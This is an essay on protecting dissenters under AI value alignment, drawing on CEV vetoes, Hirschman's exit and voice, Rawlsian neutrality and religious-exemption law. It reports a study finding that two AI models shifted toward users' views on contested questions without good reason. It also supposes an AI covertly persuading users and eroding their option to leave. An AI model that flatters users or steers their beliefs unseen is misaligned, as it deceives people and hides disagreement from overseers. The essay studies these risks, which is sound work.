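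Yudkowsky would give this veto to contributors, and not to every dissenter, because he thinks nobody has to lend their own power to something they would regret. If the contributors would wish they had never built the AI, fairness doesn't oblige them to run it. This is a good reason to let them refuse, but it isn't a reason to stop others from refusing too. A surgeon may decline to operate because it is her work, but the patient may also decline because it is his body, and under CEV everyone is in the patient's position.

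The contributor check also has a practical purpose, because contributors can walk away and take the project's money and skill with them. A commenter on the Arbital entry argues that, if the aim is to stop people from fighting over AI, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Counting everyone equally gives researchers, investors and regulators a reason to defect, because they lose most of the influence they have now. The contributor check gives some of it back. Young children and uncontacted tribes, whom Yudkowsky includes in everyone's CEV because ignoring them would be unkind, have no part in the check.

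A dissenter is therefore protected only against outcomes that the contributors also find horrible. The contributors might well block a future that enslaves artificial people but allow one that ends her religion. Even a contributor can be outvoted, because the verdict combines all the contributors' wishes.

### A veto over your own part

To protect individuals, Cederborg proposes that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about them an AI adopts. An AI that serves billions of people will adopt some preferences about any one of them, say Steve, such as wanting him healthy or wanting him punished. Steve needs this influence when the AI is adopting those preferences because, in Cederborg's view, rules won't restrain a clever AI that already wants to hurt him.

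Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) gives one version of such a rule. The AI ignores a preference about Steve unless it qualifies as concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. In the moral parliament, this would stop a hateful minority from demanding concessions for giving up its plan for hell, because the AI would no longer count the wish for hell. The rule is also milder than Dworkin's because it still counts kind wishes about other people.

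But Cederborg argues that any AI that gives individuals this influence is no longer an AI that does what a group wants. He tries to prove this with a thought experiment about a man called Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who likes to. Everyone else wants him to stop being that sort of person, and the AI can change him without side effects. People disagree about nothing else, they all accept that everyone feels equally strongly, and even Dave agrees that the group's will is to change him. Nobody cares about personal autonomy or about obeying the group for its own sake.

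If the AI leaves Dave alone, it isn't doing what the group wants. If it changes him, it acts on a preference about him that he had no influence over. So no AI can both follow the group and meet the requirement.

An obvious objection is that the case is contrived. Most real people would be appalled at an AI that rewired a man over a harmless habit, so an AI that followed their wishes would leave him alone. Cederborg's best reply is that two different designs can behave alike. If everyone cared only about cheesecake, an AI that followed the group's wishes would make as much cheesecake as possible, and so would an AI built only to make cheesecake. In the real world, a group AI spares Dave because other people happen to value autonomy. If they stop valuing it, or make an exception for his habit, he has no other protection.

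This reply works as logic, but it doesn't settle how much danger Dave is in. That depends on how firmly people believe in autonomy and whether that belief would survive extrapolation. Cederborg thinks we underestimate the danger because we picture the group as a sort of person who would object to cruelty. He compares this to expecting a man's wishes to be good for his cells. If Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave his body behind, all his cells die, even though nobody has misunderstood him. The comparison goes a little far, because cells want nothing, while a group's will is built from its members' wishes, although Dave's are only one part in eight billion.

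Yudkowsky's objection to a built-in bill of rights applies here too, because a programmer who builds in a personal veto decides something that humankind could have decided for itself. Cederborg answers that humankind has no will for the programmer to override. Until somebody picks a rule for settling disagreements, there are only individuals, and different rules produce groups that want completely different things. This seems right, though the programmer is still making a choice.

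The requirement's other weakness is the phrase "preferences about her", which Cederborg grants is unclear in some cases. If Dave's neighbors want a quiet street, that could be a preference about the street or about Dave's knuckles. Prude's wish to live in a town without racy novels raised the same difficulty for Dworkin. The veto's purpose makes the problem worse, because an AI that wants to hurt Steve can go after whatever he cares about, such as his children or a forest he loves. If preferences about Steve include only those about his body and mind, the AI can still hurt him through the forest. But if they include those about everything he cares about, a fanatic who cares about heretics gets a say over what happens to them.

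One way to draw a line is to use boundaries instead of preferences. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* compares a bacterium, which dies if its membrane breaks, with a nation that needs its borders and a mind that has to keep out manipulation. It quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. On this view, rewiring Dave crosses his boundary, but giving his neighbors earplugs doesn't. This line is much clearer, but it protects less, because cutting down Steve's forest doesn't cross his boundary either.

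Cederborg's best defense is that a vague boundary still leaves many clear cases. Courts decide what counts as a nuisance without an exact definition, and a wish to torture heretics is clearly about the heretics. He also calls the requirement necessary but not sufficient for safety. His own 2023 rule creates a harder problem, because it allows any preference that counts as concern for a person's well-being. If Dave's neighbors believe that cracking his knuckles is bad for him, the rule allows their wish to change him, and he loses the influence he was supposed to have. Removing that exception would protect Dave, but the AI would then need each person's approval before acting on anyone's concern for them, which is a problem for infants because they can't give it.

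### What a veto costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. As the required share rises, each person can expect to lose less from decisions that others make against her will. Under unanimity she can expect to lose nothing this way, because she can veto whatever would hurt her. But reaching agreement takes more time and effort with every extra person whose consent the group needs. The best rule minimizes the total of these expected losses and the time and effort of reaching agreement. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about 50%, and they expected people to want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away basic rights.

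A simple formula, which isn't from their book, shows the trade-off. Let *x* be the share that must agree:

total cost = *a*(1 − *x*)² + *bx*²

Here *a* is the cost to the outvoted if anyone at all may decide for the group, and *b* is the cost of getting everybody to agree. The total is lowest where raising *x* a little saves exactly as much as it costs, so that 2*a*(1 − *x*) = 2*bx*. This gives

*x* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

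With *b* set at 1, the totals are:

| Share that must agree | Total cost if *a* = 3 | Total cost if *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When *a* is 3, the best share is 75%, and unanimity is no better than a simple majority. When *a* is 1, the best share is 50%.

A right to leave lowers *a*, because someone who can leave never has to lose more than she would by leaving. If it lowers *a* from 3 to 1, the group can move from a three-quarters rule to a simple majority and still be better off. Exit can therefore replace part of a veto. People under a worldwide superintelligence can't leave, and they have much more to lose. If *a* is 99 for them, the best voting threshold is 99%, which still lets the rest overrule 80 million people out of 8 billion.

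These figures suit an average person who doesn't know whether she will be in the majority. Somebody who expects to lose most votes has a higher *a* than her neighbors and will want a stricter rule.

The formula also makes unanimity look easier to reach than it is, because it leaves out *hold-outs*, people who refuse their consent to get a better price for it. Suppose ten owners in a block of flats would each gain $10,000 from a new elevator, after paying their share. If all ten must agree, the last to sign can demand nearly $90,000, almost everything the others stand to gain. Each owner would like to be last, so they may never build the elevator. With billions of people, one hold-out could demand an enormous sum.

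If everyone held a veto, an AI that can read people's motives might help by counting only sincere objections, just as the contributor check already removes strategic thoughts from the contributors' votes. This would stop hold-outs from blocking a launch, but it wouldn't stop fanatics, because their objections are sincere. A single fanatic whom nothing can satisfy could still block every possible launch.

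A veto meant to slow people down can also make them hurry. In a comment on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines that an AI can launch only with the consent of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. All five agree on a design but want to study it longer. Then a new political movement threatens to take power in one of the five countries. If it does, the others may be unable to launch anything until the movement controls all five, so they have a reason to launch the design before they have finished studying it.

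A veto over one's own part burdens other people much less, because it gives its holder less to bargain with. Dave can stop the AI from changing him, but he can't stop it from curing diseases, so nobody has to buy his consent to the cures. If the others care enough about his knuckles, they can offer him money, which he can refuse. One cent from each of 8 billion people comes to $80 million.

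## Objecting from inside, and when the chance to leave gives objections force

Most dissenters will have no veto, but they can still complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked when complaining works and worried that people who can easily leave won't bother to complain. Later writers have argued almost the opposite, that leaders have no reason to listen to people who can't leave.

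### How leaving can silence complaint

Hirschman starts with an organization that has begun to do its job worse, such as a bakery whose bread is often stale. Customers can buy their bread elsewhere, which he calls exit, or complain to the baker, which he calls voice. Exit reduces sales, which gets the baker's attention but doesn't show him what is wrong. He also needs time to fix the problem, and if everyone left after the first stale loaf, the bakery would close before he could. Hirschman therefore thought a business does best with a mixture of alert and sluggish customers.

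Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though they competed with trucks, including for peanuts that had to travel some 800 miles to the ports. The shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to trucks first. Losing their business put little pressure on the railways because the government covered the losses. Without the trucks, those shippers would have had to press the management until the trains improved. An AI company with plenty of investors' money could be in a similar position. If the users who care most about its model's values move to a rival, the company loses its best critics and may not be hurt much by the lost subscriptions.

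Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes a member stay and complain for longer than she otherwise would. It helps most when leaving is possible but unattractive, because a loyal member can then credibly threaten to leave. Hirschman saw that the chance to leave complicates his argument, because it makes people less willing to complain but gives their complaints more weight.

German history offers one test of whether exit weakens voice in the long run. More than a million Germans emigrated to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. The paper *Exit and Voice* links higher emigration from a place in those years to a larger Nazi vote share there some eighty years later. Emigration one standard deviation higher goes with a vote share 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. Earlier and later waves of emigrants, who left mainly for economic reasons,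 had no comparable effect. The correlation is modest and spans a very long time, and the places that democrats left may have differed in other ways, but it is what one would expect if the people who left were the ones who would have objected.

### East Germany in 1989

For most of its history, East Germany seemed to fit Hirschman's theory. People who disliked the regime went west instead of resisting it, until the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Even after that, it let some people leave. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, which draws on more than 20,000 pages of declassified emigration applications, finds that the state was more likely to let active opponents go, although it also punished them for applying. It was also more likely to approve pensioners, and less likely to approve professionals, whose work it needed.

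In May 1989 Hungary began to open its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way around the Wall. People fled and protested at the same time, although on Hirschman's original theory the discontented should have left rather than protested. *Albert Hirschman on Liberalism and Nationalism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his later account of the Monday gatherings at a church in Leipzig. People who were waiting for permission to leave chanted "we want out." On 4 September one person shouted "I'm staying here," and a week later a crowd was chanting "we're staying here" in reply. The two groups were somewhat hostile at first but eventually marched together under the slogan "we are the people."

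In Dresden, people who had come to get out of the country helped to start an organized opposition inside it within five days. Police violently cleared would-be emigrants from the area around the railway station, which led to riots and then to more demonstrations. On 8 October a crowd staged a sit-in nearby, and a young priest persuaded a police official to let the protesters appoint representatives.

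Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, accepted that flight and protest had together brought down the East German regime, a more complicated pattern than most earlier studies had found. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass flight gave protesters a focal point. People who had complained in private for years could now see that thousands of others were just as unhappy and that this was the moment to act.

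East Germany was an unusual case, though, because it bordered West Germany, a bigger and richer country where people spoke the same language and arriving East Germans got citizenship. People living under a worldwide AI system would have no such country to move to.

### A game between a dissenter and a ruler

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game that helps to explain both the railways and Leipzig. Suppose a city council runs its schools through an AI system, which stops teaching in a minority language to save money. The lessons are worth 1 to a nurse whose children speak the language, and the saving is worth 1 to the council. The nurse can leave, complain, or put up with the change.

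Three other numbers matter. *E* is what leaving is worth to her, where staying and saying nothing counts as 0. *c* is what she loses by complaining, which might be a few evenings or, under a harsher government, her job. *L* is what the council gains from keeping her.

| What happens | The nurse gets | The council gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + *L* |
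| She complains and the council restores the lessons | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| She complains, the council ignores her, and she leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She complains, the council ignores her, and she stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

The solution starts from the last move, the nurse's choice after the council has ignored her. She leaves if *E* is above 0 and stays if it isn't. If she would stay, the council gets 1 + *L* by ignoring her and only *L* by giving in, so it ignores her. If she would leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and *L* by giving in. The council therefore gives in only when *E* is above 0 and *L* is above 1, meaning that she is willing to go and the council needs her more than it needs the money.

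Let *E* be 0.3 and *c* be 0.2, and suppose the city is short of nurses, so that *L* is 1.5. If she complains, the council gets 1.5 by restoring the lessons and 1 by letting her leave, so it restores them. She ends up with 0.8, more than the 0.3 she would get by leaving.

Now suppose she and her complaint stay the same, but the hospitals buy machines that do much of her work, and *L* falls to 0.6. The council would get 0.6 by giving in and 1 by ignoring her, so it would ignore her. Complaining and then leaving would give her 0.1, while leaving at once would give her 0.3, so she leaves without complaining.

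If the council needs her but she has nowhere to go, she does no better. With *L* at 1.5 and *E* at −0.3, the council knows she will stay, and it gets 2.5 by ignoring her. Complaining would be wasted effort, so she stays silent. Clark and colleagues think East Germany was in this position before 1989. Nobody could tell whether the regime depended on its citizens, because a ruler will ignore people who can't leave whether or not it needs them. Most observers thought the regime was stable and didn't depend much on them. When the border opened, *E* rose above 0, people protested, and the regime turned out to have needed them.

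The game can also produce Hirschman's silence. Suppose *L* stays at 1.5 but *E* rises to 0.9, perhaps because another city has excellent schools in the nurse's language. Complaining would succeed and give her 0.8, but she leaves because leaving gives her 0.9. The families who can't move lose the one person who could have won the lessons back for them. Clark and colleagues make the same point about wealthy parents who could force a public school to improve but pay for a private one instead.

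Their idea of exit includes voting for the opposition, working less and taking money out of a country, as well as moving away. So a nurse who can't leave the city might still have a credible threat if she can go on strike.

### Why silence is hard to read

Clark and colleagues then add an earlier step, in which the ruler decides whether to take the benefit away. A council that needs the nurse and knows she could leave won't cut the lessons, because it would lose either her or, if she stayed and protested, time and goodwill. The people with the most power therefore never need to complain. Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family whose motto means "to be, not to be seen" and who reportedly controlled 40% of the country's stock market in the late 1990s.

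If a group in an AI-run city makes no complaints, an auditor can't tell from the count alone whether its members are happy, have given up, or already have a system that does whatever they want.

Uncertainty can help people who have nowhere to go. If the council can't tell who would leave, people who are bluffing can complain alongside those who aren't, and the council may give in to all of them. Clark and colleagues find that this uncertainty helps citizens but not governments. They advise people who have no real threat to leave to avoid revealing that. This would be difficult under an AI system that holds everyone's job, medical and bank records, since it could estimate each person's *E* fairly well.

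The payoffs in the game don't depend on whether the dissenter deserves to win. They would be the same if the nurse were a fanatic who wanted the schools to punish heretics. Clark and colleagues point out that the benefit might be an unfair advantage over other people, in which case the ruler may be right to take it away and ignore the protests.

### Giving everybody a way out

In the game, influence goes to people with good alternatives, who are often rich or highly skilled. Clark and colleagues describe Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 that listened to industries with skilled workers and advanced technology while preying on the general population. The political theorist Mark Warren, in *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), concludes that democracies should give everyone a way out. He argues that speaking up also favors people with education, time and connections, so those who have none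 of these usually say nothing when a public service is a monopoly. If every family had a voucher to spend at any school, even parents who never attend a meeting would have influence, because schools would have to compete for them.

Schoppa (2022), in *Taking Voice Seriously*, doubts that this would work for most public services. Losing one patient hardly affects a hospital, particularly if another takes her place. Most towns have only a few hospitals, so people can move between mediocre ones without making any of them better. In Schoppa's view, governments respond well when leaving is very easy and when it is nearly impossible. They respond worst in between, where leaving is too difficult to be much of a threat but easy enough to stop people from organizing. A choice among three AI assistants with similar values might well fall in this middle range.

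Schoppa also thinks that Clark and colleagues leave out much of what voice does. The ruler in their model knows everything and wants only to keep as much as possible, but a real ruler may not know how much a policy hurts people. Schoppa borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely raise water fees fivefold. Everyone needs water and nobody can move somewhere cheaper, so people have a strong reason to organize. A careful dictator would raise the fees in steps and back down at the first signs of protest.

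These arguments are more compatible than they first appear. People without an exit can still inform a ruler who wants to know how they are doing, and they can threaten to make trouble for one who needs their cooperation. They have no leverage over a ruler who neither cares how they are doing nor needs their cooperation.

### A ruler that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could bring this about without seizing power. Economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, one sensible replacement at a time, that need disappears. A government that lives off taxes on AI companies has less reason to please people who earn wages. In the game, *L* falls below 1 for nearly everyone, as it did for the nurse.

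Oil has had a similar effect. Clark and colleagues explain that a government with enough revenue from natural resources doesn't have to tax its citizens, so it doesn't have to offer them a say in return. The effect depends on the share of its revenue that comes from resources, since a country with plenty of oil may still need tax revenue.

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can matter to a government without working. Pensioners in democracies do very well because they vote. The council might no longer need the nurse at the hospital but still need her vote at the next election. This reply holds as long as elections decide who governs. But a leader who ignores an election result needs police and officials to go along with it, and while human police might refuse, automated police would refuse only if somebody had built them to.

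Another reply is that everyone will have an AI to look after their interests, but this doesn't help the nurse when *L* is 0.6. Even if her AI wrote the complaint in seconds and brought *c* close to 0, the council would still ignore her. An honest adviser would be more useful earlier, when it could warn people that they were about to lose their bargaining power.

Clark and colleagues note that oil and other resource wealth didn't undermine democracy in Norway, Canada, Britain or the United States, because it arrived after their democratic institutions were well established. They also explain why a ruler might agree to such institutions. If people suspect that he will soon stop needing them, they won't trust his promises and may take their money elsewhere now, so he has to accept limits that he can't easily remove later. Dissenters who want guarantees from an AI-run order should therefore ask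 for them while it still depends on human work. The comparison with oil is a little too optimistic, though, because Norway's government still needed Norwegians to run the country after it found oil.

An AI system also differs from a king or an oil state in that its designers specify what it values. They could make it give weight to a dissenter's consent even if it has no use for her work, which would amount to setting *L* above 1 by hand. They could also make people's well-being one of its goals, so that complaints from people who can't leave would be useful to it. Anyone with the power to amend the specification could remove either protection.

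### Keeping disagreement visible

Even a system designed to hear objections can lose them. One reason is that AI models trained on people's ratings tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, since people give higher ratings to answers they agree with. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) points out that such a model can appear to represent everybody. If Prude asks whether a town should ban racy novels, the model leans toward yes, and if Lewd asks, it leans toward no. It covers both views across its conversations, but neither man learns why the other disagrees. A dissenter might have a long and sympathetic talk with such a system about its rules without her objection reaching anyone else.

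Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to do three things when people disagree about values: admit when a view is only one of several reasonable ones, point out the conflict instead of smoothing it over, and change its position only in response to new arguments or evidence, not because the user keeps insisting. If insistence were enough, the most stubborn group would get its way, whether or not it had the best case.

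Vishwarupe and colleagues tested two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 samples and GPT-4o on 100. Both tended to move toward the user's view on contested questions without giving good reasons for the change. The test was small, and both models are now well behind the best ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that somebody has to decide which reasons count as good, and people with different values may disagree about that too.

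A model can also hide disagreement by giving a moderate answer. Suppose half of a population wants strict rules, at 9 on a 10-point scale, and the other half wants loose ones, at 1. An answer of 5 looks balanced, but nobody holds that view. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, calls this danger "alignment-induced consensus." Training rewards a calm institutional tone that acknowledges every perspective and recommends compromise, which can make incompatible values look like a single reasonable position. Courts handle this better when they publish dissenting opinions. The ruling still binds everyone, but the losing argument stays on record, and a later court may adopt it.

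### Values that can change

An objection that everyone can see does little good if nobody can change the system. Freedman's jury of small models is one way to make changes cheap. Freedman first uses a large survey to learn a few basic scoring functions, *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, that together capture how people's preferences differ. A juror's score for an answer is then a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ

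To add a new person, the developers only have to find that person's weights, and Freedman cites evidence that as few as ten comparisons between answers can be enough. People can also replace the jury's voting rule if they think it is unfair. Freedman cites a proof that ordinary training on pooled ratings has a hidden voting rule, which is in effect a Borda count. This method gives each option points based on its place in each person's ranking, and it can give minorities too little weight.

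The scoring functions stay fixed, however, so no set of weights can express a dissenter's objection to something that none of them measures. Suppose nobody in the original survey cared how the system treats insects. Someone who cares deeply about insects would get a juror whose votes don't reflect that concern. The jurors also choose only among answers that another model has drafted. A new large survey could add a scoring function for insects, but Freedman hopes to avoid that expense, and it wouldn't change which answers the jurors can choose from.

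### Minds the system has not steered

People may also stop objecting because the system has talked them out of it. It could do this covertly, by slipping arguments for a rule into conversations about something else. A parent who asks when the school bus leaves might hear in passing how much money the city has saved on language lessons, without realizing that the system was trying to persuade her. Designers could forbid this in the value specification, and auditors could look for it in samples of conversations.

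A ban on hidden persuasion would still let the system argue openly. It could answer every complaint with a friendly, well-informed case for the current rules, and some of the people who complained might change their minds.

There is nothing wrong with open argument in itself, and some of those people may have been mistaken. A person who knows that someone is trying to persuade her can also ask for a second opinion. But the system can talk to everyone, while a dissenter can talk only to the people she knows. The system could also change people's minds about leaving. If it convinces the nurse that life in other cities is worse than she thought, her own estimate of *E* drops below 0, and her threat to leave disappears even though she is still free to go.

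## Exemptions for people who stay

A dissenter who can't change a rule may still ask to be excused from it. She has an obvious case if the people who made the rule were prejudiced against her, but it is less obvious what they owe her if they treated every view fairly and she still can't live with the result.

### Three kinds of neutrality

Suppose a city uses an AI system to schedule school exams, and the system picks Saturdays. This choice could be neutral between ways of life in at least three senses.

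A rule has *neutrality of aim* if nobody chose it to help or hinder a particular way of life. A city's rule that exams are held on Saturdays meets this standard if the city only wanted a convenient day, but not if officials hoped to keep observant Jews out of university.

A rule has *neutrality of justification* if the reasons for it don't rest on a disputed view of how to live. Anyone can see the point of using halls that stand empty on Saturdays. But if officials rejected Sunday because God made it a day of rest, an atheist would have no reason to accept their argument, even if they had no wish to convert or exclude anybody.

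A rule has *neutrality of effect* if it makes no way of life harder to follow than any other. Saturday exams lack this neutrality, even if the aim and reasons behind them are innocent, because observant Jews and Seventh-day Adventists won't sit exams on their Sabbath. Sunday exams would burden some Christians, and Friday exams some Muslims. John Rawls, the American philosopher whose work dominates this debate, wanted states to be neutral in aim but thought neutrality of effect impossible.

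A city can therefore be as neutral as Rawls asked and still keep a Sabbath-observing pupil out of university. Letting her sit a different exam paper on Sunday would remove most of the burden without requiring the city to find a day that suits everyone.

Neutrality of effect is easier to approach in what an AI writes than in the rules it applies, because a paragraph can describe two opposing views, while a single exam can be held on only one day of the week. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a test for answers on controversial topics called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their view, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. The second condition can reduce overall approval, since an answer that satisfies 90% of one side and 60% of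 the other would lose to one that satisfies 55% of each.

### Rawls and Raz on disagreement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that free people will keep disagreeing about religion and the good life even if they all think carefully and in good faith. He called this *reasonable pluralism*. If he is right, a state can't get everyone to share one doctrine without force. It can still hope for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same political principles for different reasons. Human rights are a common example. Gabriel (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that some people support them because they think human life is sacred, some because they see a contract between citizen and state, and some because rights have a good record of preventing harm.

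Rawls's consensus includes only people willing to live with others on fair terms. That excludes the fanatic who wants to punish heretics, and the state may restrain him. The Sabbath-observing pupil is included because she accepts religious liberty and equal opportunity, and she can appeal to both when she asks to take an exam on Sunday instead of on the Sabbath.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the Oxford legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended *perfectionism*, the view that a state may favor good ways of life over bad or empty ones. He argued that freedom is valuable because it lets people build their lives from worthwhile options, which often need public support. He opposed forcing people into good lives because force takes away that freedom. A government that followed his view might subsidize orchestras and tax casinos, but it wouldn't jail people for gambling.

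Perfectionism makes it easier to decide who deserves an exemption. If another pupil wants to miss the Saturday exam for a video-game tournament, a perfectionist city can judge that the Sabbath is more worth protecting. A neutral city needs another reason to treat the two pupils differently, perhaps that the pupil who keeps the Sabbath believes she has a duty to miss the exam, while the other only has a strong desire to.

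The drawback is that somebody has to judge which lives are good. If an AI system does this, a dissenter whose religion it judges empty would get neither a subsidy nor an exemption. But a supposedly neutral system may make similar judgments without disclosing them. Neuman warns that a model whose answers constantly appeal to rights, inclusion and tolerance may be expressing one particular morality, and that calling those answers unbiased makes that morality the standard for judging all others.

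### Fair principles for AI

Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies Rawls's approach to AI. He argues that even if we discovered the true moral theory, we couldn't convince everyone of it by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful AI would impose it on people who disagree. He therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair. He discusses three ways to find them, each with different implications for dissenters.

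One approach is to look for a worldwide overlapping consensus, with human rights as the leading candidate. A dissenter can share in this consensus for her own reasons, but if she rejects it, it is less complete than its supporters hoped. Gabriel admits that talk of such a consensus on AI may be premature. He cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found agreement on words such as "fairness" but large differences over what they meant. Companies wrote more of the guidelines than any other group, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

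Under Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Defenders of a rule can then tell a dissenter that she would have agreed to it if she hadn't known who she was. This is a weak reply if she never actually agreed. But the veil can also support an exemption for her, because people who might turn out to keep the Sabbath have a reason to write one into the rules.

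The strength of that reason depends on how they choose. Suppose missing the exam lowers an observant pupil's welfare by 50 on some scale, and the taxes for a Sunday sitting lower everybody's by 0.2. If one person in 100 is observant, somebody behind the veil can expect to lose 50/100 = 0.5 without the Sunday sitting, so she would pay for it. If only one in 10,000 is observant, she can expect to lose 0.005 and wouldn't pay. People choose this way if they maximize their average prospects, and Neuman notes that the economist John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism from such a choice. People who look first at whoever would be worst off, as Rawls recommended, would pay for the Sunday sitting in both cases.

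In experiments, people lean somewhat toward Rawls. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Those who didn't know their own position more often chose AI principles that put the worst-off first, and more often stood by that choice on reflection. This is encouraging for small minorities, but the studies hid people's positions and not their religions, and people can't forget lifelong beliefs for an experiment.

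Gabriel's remaining option is a democratic process in which people discuss and vote on the principles. Dissenters who lose the vote have still had an equal say, which gives the result a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument can't provide. Gabriel also wants any process to account for the possibility of widespread moral error, since past societies accepted serious injustices. Exemptions could help the majority notice such errors, because people who live by a different rule can show how well it works.

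In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with whatever principles come out of a fair process. They think it isn't enough for an AI to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard adequately addresses the need to justify an AI's conduct to the people it affects. As LaCroix explains, a system could count as aligned on this view while people still disagree about its values. To call the system misaligned, a dissenter would have to show that the process was unfair or that the system doesn't follow its own principles, not just that she rejects them. LaCroix thinks dissenters will often be able to show this, because some people always have more influence over a process than others, and even a fair process can't guarantee that a system measures the right things or that outsiders can check it.

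Someone who has fairly lost a collective decision still needs a way to challenge decisions in her own case. Schuster and Kilov, in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), compare AI systems with unelected officials such as public health officers. People have good reason to accept these officials' controversial decisions if elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials can give reasonable justifications that people can contest. Schuster and Kilov would put less effort into involving the public in training AI and more into making it accountable to the people it makes decisions about. Someone who challenges a decision might, for example, ask for an exemption.

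### Barry's dilemma

The British philosopher Brian Barry thought that most exemptions were a mistake. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), he argued that if a rule has a good enough justification, everyone should obey it, and if it doesn't, the government should repeal it. Since 1976, for example, British law has let Sikhs in turbans ride motorcycles without a helmet. By Barry's reasoning, if helmets save enough lives to justify requiring them, Sikhs should have to wear them too, and otherwise every rider should be free to take the risk. He did accept a few exemptions on practical grounds.

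Barry also denied that a religious objection is like a disability. Someone who can't walk lacks the opportunity to climb stairs, but a Sikh can put on a helmet and chooses not to. In his view, a fair law gives people the same options, and they decide how to use them.

One answer is that a rule can be worth having even though it does more harm than good to a few people. Suppose 1,000 riders must wear helmets, and the added safety is worth 10 units to each of them. For 980 riders, the only harm is discomfort, which counts as 1 unit. The other 20 are Sikhs, who would have to give up a religious duty, a harm of 30 units each.

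| Policy | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0 |
| Helmets for everyone | 980 × 9 − 20 × 20 = 8,420 |
| Helmets for everyone except Sikhs | 980 × 9 = 8,820 |

The exemption is better than either option Barry offers. He could reply that it should then cover every rider who objects to helmets as strongly as Sikhs do. Perhaps it should, but the police would have no visible sign, like a turban, of how strongly those riders object.

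Another answer is that some rules achieve their purpose without full compliance. If each person with a disease would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, the disease stops spreading once the immune share of the population is above

1 − 1/*R*

For measles, *R* is around 15, so about 93% of people must be immune to prevent an epidemic. With a perfect vaccine, the government could therefore exempt nearly 7% of people. The vaccination requirement is justified, and so are some exemptions from it, as long as they are few.

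If 10% of people want to be excused, the government has to choose among them. The AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk based on the philosopher John Broome's work, argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and makes a case for randomness in algorithmic decisions. The government could first excuse people the vaccine would endanger, then hold a lottery that gives better odds to people with stronger objections.

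Barry's point about choice is harder to answer, because people have some control over how they act on their beliefs. But they can't drop a belief at will. The Sabbath-observing pupil has the same exam timetable as her classmates, yet only she has to choose between university and what she takes to be God's command.

### Three American cases

American courts have argued about exemptions for decades, mostly religious ones.

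*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned three Amish and Mennonite fathers who took their children out of school after eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. A local court fined them $5 each. They argued that high school would draw their children away from a religious life on the land. The US Supreme Court agreed that the law seriously threatened their religion. It also thought that another year or two of school would add little, because Amish teenagers learned farming and housekeeping at home and grew up to support themselves. All seven justices who took part sided with Jonas Yoder, but William Douglas dissented over the other two fathers because nobody had asked their children what they wanted.

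The Court stressed that the Amish claim was religious. It said that someone who rejected modern values for philosophical reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, wouldn't have the same right. Many people who reject an AI's value specification will have philosophical reasons like Thoreau's rather than religious ones.

In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), by contrast, the Supreme Court refused an exemption. A drug rehabilitation center in Oregon had fired Alfred Smith and Galen Black for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Oregon then refused them unemployment benefits because possessing peyote was a crime there, even for worship. The Court upheld the refusal by 6 to 3. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the six, held that the Constitution doesn't generally excuse believers from a neutral law that applies to everyone.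 He feared that excusing them would let people obey only the laws their consciences accepted.

In *Smith*, Scalia left exemptions to legislatures and admitted that small religions would do worse than large ones as a result. The Native American Church did rather well, since Oregon protected the religious use of peyote in 1991 and Congress protected its use by Native Americans in 1994. A less sympathetic group might have waited much longer. If an AI system followed *Smith*, dissenters would have to get their exemptions from whoever writes the value specification.

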